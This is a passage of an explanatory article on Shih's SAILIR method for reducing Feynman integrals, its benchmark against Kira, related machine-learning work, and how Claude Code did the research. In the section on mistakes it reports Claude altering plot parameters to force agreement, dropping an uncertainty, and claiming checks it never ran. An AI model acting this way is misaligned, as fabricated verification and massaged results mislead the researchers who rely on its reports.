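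1. The network picks an identity with seed (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3). The target becomes −18 I(1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, −3) + I(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, −3), plus eight subsector terms. Both of these integrals still have weight (7, 3).
2. A different identity with the same seed replaces the second of them with −47 I(1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, −3) − 36 I(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3), plus four subsector terms. Those four cancel four of the earlier eight. The sum is now −65 I(1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, −3) − 36 I(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3), plus four subsector terms.
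3. An identity with seed (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −2) replaces I(1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, −3) with 47 I(1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, −2) − I(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, −2), plus ten subsector terms.

The highest weight in the original sector is now (7, 2), so the worker stops. It has replaced one integral with 17, each of which needs its own worker unless its reduction is already stored.

### When the weight rises before it falls

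A second example starts from I(1, 0, −1, 1, 2, 0, 0), which has weight (4, 1). SAILIR's first step raises the highest weight to (5, 2). The highest weight then returns to (4, 1), rises to (5, 1), falls to (5, 0), and reaches (4, 0) at step eight, where the worker stops.

Shih also tried two simple rules on this integral, for 50 steps each. The first always chose the action that gave the lowest maximum weight. That weight never fell below its starting value and ended at (4, 5), with 21 integrals left to reduce in the sector. The second always chose the action that left the fewest such integrals. The number fell to one and stayed there, but only because the rule repeatedly raised the power of a single propagator, and the maximum weight ended at (11, 0).

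The second rule, however, failed only because the trial continued past step 11. At that step, the only integral left to reduce had weight (3, 0), which is below the starting weight, so a worker would have stopped there and reported success. SAILIR took eight steps but left eight integrals to reduce, six of them in subsectors.

The integral is also a poor test case, because it equals zero. Only one propagator in its denominator contains the second loop momentum, and that propagator is massless, so the integral vanishes for the same reason as I(a) at m = 0. According to Niu and colleagues, a program can detect and discard sectors whose integrals vanish before it generates any equations. Shih counts all 63 sectors as non-trivial, so SAILIR apparently assigns workers to integrals that it could set to zero.

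### Sixteen integrals against Kira

For the benchmark, Shih picked 16 integrals with all six propagators, one for each combination of r from 10 to 13 and s from 4 to 7. SAILIR and Kira both reduced all of them to the family's 16 master integrals. This task differed slightly from SAILIR's training, where the scrambles started from corner integrals, not all of which are masters.

Seven of the 16 results show the pattern:

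| Weight (r, s) | Kira: time | SAILIR: ideal time | Kira: memory | SAILIR: memory per worker | SAILIR: jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 8 s | 601 s | 0.16 GB | 2.8 GB | 3,815 |
| (13, 4) | 36 s | 1,508 s | 0.64 GB | 2.7 GB | 9,096 |
| (13, 6) | 371 s | 1,947 s | 2.7 GB | 3.3 GB | 19,135 |
| (10, 7) | 1,040 s | 4,852 s | 4.6 GB | 3.5 GB | 11,442 |
| (11, 7) | 1,467 s | 1,496 s | 5.7 GB | 3.1 GB | 11,292 |
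| (12, 7) | 2,086 s | 5,510 s | 7.0 GB | 3.6 GB | 23,244 |
| (13, 7) | 3,087 s | 3,240 s | 8.7 GB | 3.4 GB | 26,553 |

Kira's memory use grew 55-fold from the easiest integral to the hardest, while SAILIR's stayed near 3 GB per worker. SAILIR needed less memory than Kira only at s = 7. It took 72 times as long as Kira on the easiest integral. At s = 7, it took about as long as Kira on two of the hardest integrals, and 2.6 and 4.7 times as long on the other two.

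### Does SAILIR remove the memory bottleneck?

Shih writes that this approach could entirely overcome the memory limit of Laporta-based programs. Memory use per worker does stay flat, but Shih's cluster had room for about 330 workers at once. At full capacity, they would use about a terabyte in total, more than 100 times Kira's peak, though no single machine would need much of it. A physicist with one small computer could run the workers one after another in 3 GB, but even at ten seconds each, the 26,553 jobs for the hardest integral would take three days, compared with 51 minutes for Kira.

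The reported times also understate how long the method takes. Shih reports an "ideal parallel time", the length of the longest chain of jobs that have to wait for one another, which assumes unlimited processors and no delay in starting jobs. The actual time was typically 1.5 to 2 times as long, so Kira would have finished first on all 16 integrals. It also isn't entirely clear how much computing power each worker uses, since the paper describes a worker both as a single-processor job and as one that spreads part of its work over 16 cores.

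SAILIR saves memory on unusual integrals. Their family has six propagators, so an r between 10 and 13 means four to seven extra propagator powers, and the numerator power is seven. Berman, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient AI-Inspired Reduction of Feynman Integrals via Tube Seeding*, note that real calculations typically involve few extra propagator powers, although numerator powers can be large. Real calculations also usually need all the integrals up to some numerator power, and a Laporta program can reduce many of those from one set of equations. SAILIR could also reuse stored results across integrals, but Shih measured each integral separately.

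Kira ran with its default settings, which may use more memory than necessary. In tests by Niu and colleagues on a larger two-loop family, the same version of Kira used 13.8 GB by default and 6.2 GB with a tighter limit on seeds, although the tighter run left 37 more integrals unreduced. The program FIRE used 1.0 GB and left nine. Default Kira used at most 2.6 times as much memory as SAILIR, a ratio hardly larger than the one between Kira's two settings. Because the families are different, this comparison only suggests that default Kira may be a weak baseline, and running FIRE on Shih's 16 integrals would be a better test.

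Shih calls the triangle-box "relatively simple" and expects the advantage to grow on harder families. That is plausible for each worker's memory use. But a harder family would also have more valid actions at each step and more integrals to reduce, and it would need a newly trained network. No results for a larger family appear to have been published. The paper also does not test the same beam search with an untrained ranking of the actions. Given how Fei and Liu's search performed on amplitudes, this comparison is the one most needed to show how much the network contributes.

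### Learning which equations to write down

Most other machine learning for this task keeps the Laporta algorithm and tries to choose its equations better. Von Hippel and Wilhelm used FunSearch, which has a large language model repeatedly rewrite short programs and keeps the best ones. The programs decided which seeds to include. The search rediscovered the rule that needs only 92 seeds and, in one example, found a slight improvement. A more specialized search without a language model, which combined a fixed set of operations, found the same best solution in 30 generations. Song and colleagues also searched for better seeding in 2025 and arrived at an "elliptic" rule, as Berman and colleagues describe it.

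Zeng tried reinforcement learning on the bubble integral I(3, 3). The network chose which identity to generate and which integral to eliminate, and was penalized for each arithmetic operation. Because nearly every step is penalized, this setup avoids the sparse rewards that Shih gives as a reason for not using reinforcement learning. The best result took 74 operations, compared with 237 for an optimized human-designed scheme. Only two of 32 training runs reached 74, and simulated annealing, a general-purpose trial-and-error method, also reached it. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a November 2026 survey, notes that reinforcement learning for reduction has been demonstrated only on the one-loop bubble.

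The strongest later result came in June 2026 from Berman and colleagues, including Zeng and Wilhelm. They applied reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search to bubble integrals, and both methods selected seeds in a narrow strip between the target and the masters. An AI coding agent also found a strip after the team told it that the number of seeds might need to grow only in proportion to the powers. The team could then write down by hand a rule that uses 2a + 3b − 5 seeds for I(a, b). For I(50, 50), that is 245 seeds, whereas the full square of seeds up to that point contains about 2,600.

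They extended the rule, which they call *tube seeding*, to a two-loop family with eight propagators, three numerator factors and 113 master integrals. To reduce all 66 integrals with a total numerator power of 10 and no extra propagator powers, they split the targets into groups, each with its own tubes of seeds. This took 79 minutes and used at most 21 GB. The recent improved rule, run in the same program, took 7.4 hours and used 220 GB. These runs used fixed numbers for the momenta, as Shih's did, and getting a full formula would require repeating them many times.

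Nobody has run SAILIR and tube seeding on the same integrals, but tube seeding has the better evidence so far. It cut memory use by a factor of ten on a much harder family, ran faster, and reduced a whole set of integrals of the kind that calculations need. It also requires no network once the rule is known, and existing Laporta programs could adopt it by changing how they select seeds.

Conventional programs have kept improving too. SecRed, the program by Niu and colleagues, uses no machine learning. It works through one sector at a time and passes on only the equations that add something new. For the four-loop family with 10 billion potential equations, it reduced 15,602 integrals at fixed numerical values in 75 minutes, with a peak of 387 GB.

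AI agents have also been used for a related step, choosing master integrals that are easy to evaluate. In *Agent-guided construction of Feynman integral bases*, Petit Rosàs and Torres Bobadilla (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to do this for two difficult two-loop families. For the one with 232 masters, the agent made about 155 accepted changes over eight days. It proposed the candidates, and conventional programs, including Kira, ran the reductions needed to test them. Those reductions took most of the computing time, with a single one for the hardest sector running for six to ten hours on 100 cores.

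## How the research was done with Claude Code

Shih is the sole author of both papers, but Claude Code did the hands-on work under his supervision. According to the March paper's acknowledgements, Claude Code used two versions of Anthropic's Claude model, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It did the programming, training and analysis, made the plots and tables, and contributed significantly to the text.

### Who did what

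Shih says in his August 2026 slides that he communicated with Claude Code entirely through text chat and that it worked through drafts of the papers with him.

Rutgers University credits Shih with the idea behind the method, which came to him after years of solving Rubik's cubes with his children. In the March paper, Shih also thanks Claude for "meaningful contributions to brainstorming and problem solving". His acknowledgement in the April paper is nearly identical but leaves this out. He doesn't say who proposed smaller ideas such as the soft loss, the limit on added terms and undoing scrambles in order of weight.

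The names of the three public code repositories all begin with "RL", the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, although none of the final networks uses it. Perhaps the projects started with reinforcement learning and later switched methods, but Shih doesn't say.

Shih doesn't explain why Claude is not a co-author, but he may have had no choice. Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz writes in *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, that he wanted to list Claude as a co-author of a physics paper, but that arXiv forbids it because a language model can't take responsibility for the content. Schwartz also co-wrote both earlier papers whose models Shih set out to beat.

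### Speed and mistakes

In the August slides, Shih calls Claude Code "insanely fast" but says it made "tons of mistakes" and kept forgetting things. He told Rutgers University that it could work around the clock and sometimes repeated the same errors. He says the projects would have failed without constant supervision and detailed cross-checking. He found the projects exhilarating and extremely frustrating.

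Shih says the work took about two months and estimates that it would have taken 6 to 12 months with a human collaborator. He has no direct comparison, because nobody did the same project without an agent. It's unclear from the slides whether the two months cover one paper or both. He calls the projects risky because they took him into new subfields, which also makes it harder to estimate how long they would otherwise have taken.

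Shih gives no examples of the mistakes, but Schwartz gives many. In December 2025, Schwartz used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to calculate the distribution of a number that describes the shape of the debris from electron-positron collisions. The standard approximation breaks down at one point of the distribution, and the aim was to repair it there. Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts and could not edit any files or paste in his own calculations. Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks and had a 20-page draft after three days. The draft looked professional until Schwartz read it closely:

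- **Adjusted plots.** Claude had changed parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In one plot, it dropped a source of uncertainty that it judged too large, then smoothed the curve.
- **A wrong central formula.** Claude had copied the formula on which all the later results depended from a different physical system, without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to find the problem. Claude then fixed it after a short prompt.
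- **Empty checks.** Claude reported that it had verified results when it had not, and produced plausible justifications for formulas that it had never derived.

Schwartz had two other models, GPT and Gemini, check the calculations before he checked them himself. They caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms. The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student.

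Shih's project was easier to check than Schwartz's in one respect, because numerical checks and the known short forms of the test expressions would soon have exposed any algebra errors by the agent. But such checks can't show whether an experiment is a fair comparison or whether the text describes the code correctly. Shih was also working in areas that were new to him, whereas Schwartz had deliberately picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself.

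### Claude as a graduate student

Shih told Rutgers University that Claude was working "like a graduate student would", doing all the hands-on work a student would normally do on his projects. This has a consequence for real students because, as Schwartz points out, such routine work is one of the main ways they learn.

Jack Hughes, the chair of Shih's department, told the university that research with AI agents could "massively accelerate" the field and that students and postdocs urgently need training in it. Shih is already teaching his group to guide such systems and check what they produce. He thinks universities may eventually need courses in "vibe coding" and "vibe research", in which a scientist directs an AI system instead of doing each step by hand. Neither explains how students would learn to spot a wrong formula if they no longer derive formulas themselves.

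In May, Shih raised a related worry in slides for a symposium at the University of Michigan, where he asked how to protect the future of graduate students and postdocs. He repeated the question at Brookhaven National Laboratory in June. By August he had dropped the question, though he still called for training. He also now described Claude as a "hands-on collaborator" instead of a "graduate student", and he gave 6 to 12 months, his earlier estimate for a student, as the time needed with a collaborator.

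Schwartz advises students to learn what the models do well and badly, and suggests that those who want a scientific career consider experimental work, because computation cannot replace measurement.

### What other people can check

Shih has published the code for both papers. The test expressions for the March paper came from the two earlier teams, so neither he nor Claude could choose favourable ones. The earlier models were also public. Dersy gave feedback on the draft of the March paper, and Zeng on the draft of the April paper.

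The best independent evidence comes from the rerun of the released amplitude networks by Fei and Liu:

| Particles | Unsolved, according to Shih | Unsolved in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 36 | 38 |
| 6 | 63 | 61 |

The match is close but not exact, partly because Fei and Liu kept the 165 expressions that Shih had removed and counted only brackets in the numerator. They also ran their finite-field check on the networks' outputs. If Claude's code had changed the value of expressions, this check would very probably have exposed it.

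The rerun tested the finished networks but not the program that trained them. Confirming that the published training procedure produces such networks would require training new ones from scratch, which would also allow a test of the surprisingly large gain from the soft loss. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a rerun of the dilogarithm network or SAILIR.

Fei and Liu also had help from AI. They used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, mainly for programming and running the computations.

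### Discrepancies in the papers

The April 2026 versions of the two papers contain several statements that don't agree with each other:

| Paper | Topic | One place | Another place |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Failed rollouts rescued by backtracking | About 72% | 84%, 41% and 53% for four, five and six particles |
| March | Terms the amplitude network accepts | 10 for four or five particles, 30 for six | 25 |
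| March | Largest cut in the failure rate | A factor of 80 | 399 failures against 6, a factor of about 66 |
| April | Prime number used for coefficients | 1009 | 2³¹ − 1 |
| April | Training examples | About 1.06 million | About 50,000 to 100,000 |
| April | Memory saved on the four integrals with s = 7 | A factor of 2 to 3 | Factors of 1.3 to 2.6 |

Most of these have a likely explanation. The 72% is close to the 74% implied by the final failure counts and the share of tests that needed backtracking, so it may describe the final runs. Dividing a rounded 8% by a rounded 0.1% gives the factor of 80. SAILIR's training examples came from about 80,000 scrambles, so the lower figure probably counts scrambles.

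The 10-term limit is harder to explain as a limit on rewriting alone, because Shih describes it as a limit on the length of the input.

The use of two primes looks like a leftover from an earlier version. SAILIR's network receives the logarithm of each coefficient's size, divided by 20. With the prime 2³¹ − 1, the logarithm can reach about 20.8, so the result is at most about 1. With 1009, the logarithm never exceeds 6.3. That part of the network was evidently designed for the larger prime, but the worked examples and the benchmark use the smaller one.

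None of these discrepancies changes a main result, though the factor of 80 and the memory saving both err in Shih's favour. They resemble a problem that Schwartz had with Claude, whose drafts still contained forgotten sections and repetitions from earlier stages. But people make such slips too. The error in Cheung and colleagues' six-particle training data, for instance, dates from before Claude Code existed. Nobody can tell from the papers whether Shih or Claude wrote a given sentence.

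### Other physics done with AI in 2026

Other physicists have divided the work between people and AI differently. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (February 2026) used AI for a single difficult step. They studied amplitudes without loops in which only one gluon has negative helicity, whereas the Parke-Taylor formula applies when two do.

Physicists often assume that these amplitudes are zero. In the usual argument, every positive-helicity gluon has the spinor of gluon 1, the negative-helicity one, as its reference spinor. The product of any two polarization vectors then vanishes. There aren't enough momenta in the numerators to pair with all the polarization vectors, so every term in the amplitude contains at least one such product, and the amplitude vanishes.

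The argument doesn't cover the case where ⟨1a⟩ is zero, because this choice puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator of gluon a's polarization vector. Guevara and colleagues show that the amplitude can be nonzero when all the angle brackets vanish and the square brackets don't. This can't happen with real momenta in ordinary spacetime, but it can with complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions.

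Their general formula for six gluons has 32 terms. For one special range of momenta, the results for up to six gluons simplify to short products, which suggested a formula for any number of gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to conjecture that formula, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The team checked the formula by hand with a recursion equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams, and confirmed that it has several properties such amplitudes must have. Shih's network does a different kind of simplification, shortening one given expression rather than finding the pattern behind an infinite family.

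A more recent example comes from the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. *The Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) contains a proof that ChatGPT Astra found. The author asked the model to look for a new step in an existing argument and to try to simplify its induction. The model returned a first version of the proof, which the author checked and rewrote. A few days after the model found its proof, OpenAI released another proof of the formula that seems to take a different approach.

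| Work | Who chose the problem | What the AI did | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shih's two papers | Shih | Code, experiments, analysis and much of the text | Shih, and Fei and Liu for the amplitude networks |
| Schwartz's collision paper | Schwartz | All calculations, plots and drafts | GPT and Gemini, then Schwartz |
| Guevara and colleagues | Physicists, according to Schwartz | Conjectured and proved the main formula | The team, by hand |
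| *The Mézard-Parisi formula* | Its author | Found the first version of the proof | Its author |

Schwartz understands that the OpenAI model worked fairly autonomously on the gluon calculation, but he writes that physicists still had to point the models in the right direction in every project he discusses, including his own.

### Could the agent have worked alone?

Shih told Rutgers University that whether AI systems can become fully autonomous is "the trillion-dollar question". Some people expect "10,000 Einsteins", a phrase Shih's slides pair with Schwartz's name, to leave humans watching from the side. Shih thought it much more likely that AI would let scientists do more than they can today.

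Schwartz is more cautious in his essay than that phrase suggests. He rates Claude Opus 4.5 at the level of a second-year graduate student and says that the models lack "taste", the sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. By simple extrapolation, he expects them to reach the level of a PhD graduate or a postdoc around March 2027.

Shih and four colleagues have since built ColliderBench, which tests how well agents working without a supervisor can reproduce published searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The first version has ten tasks drawn from four searches. An agent receives the paper, a description of the task and guides to the software. The papers often omit details, so the agent has to fill the gaps using judgment about the physics. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but according to Shih, no agent working alone beat one working with a human.

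Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a test closer to Shih's kind of project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the ones Shih had. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

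The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had nearly all the same problems.

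Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Still, the results fit Shih's account of an agent that is quick at hands-on work but needs somebody to judge its work. The spin-glass proof from October is consistent with this, because the author supplied the question and suggested where to look, and a proof is either right or wrong. An agent doing open-ended research has to decide for itself what would count as a good answer.

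Shih's supervision did not cover everything either. He did not compare his amplitude networks with an untrained search, a test that Fei and Liu later ran. He doesn't say whether he or Claude considered it. With an agent to write the code, the test would probably have added little time to a two-month project.
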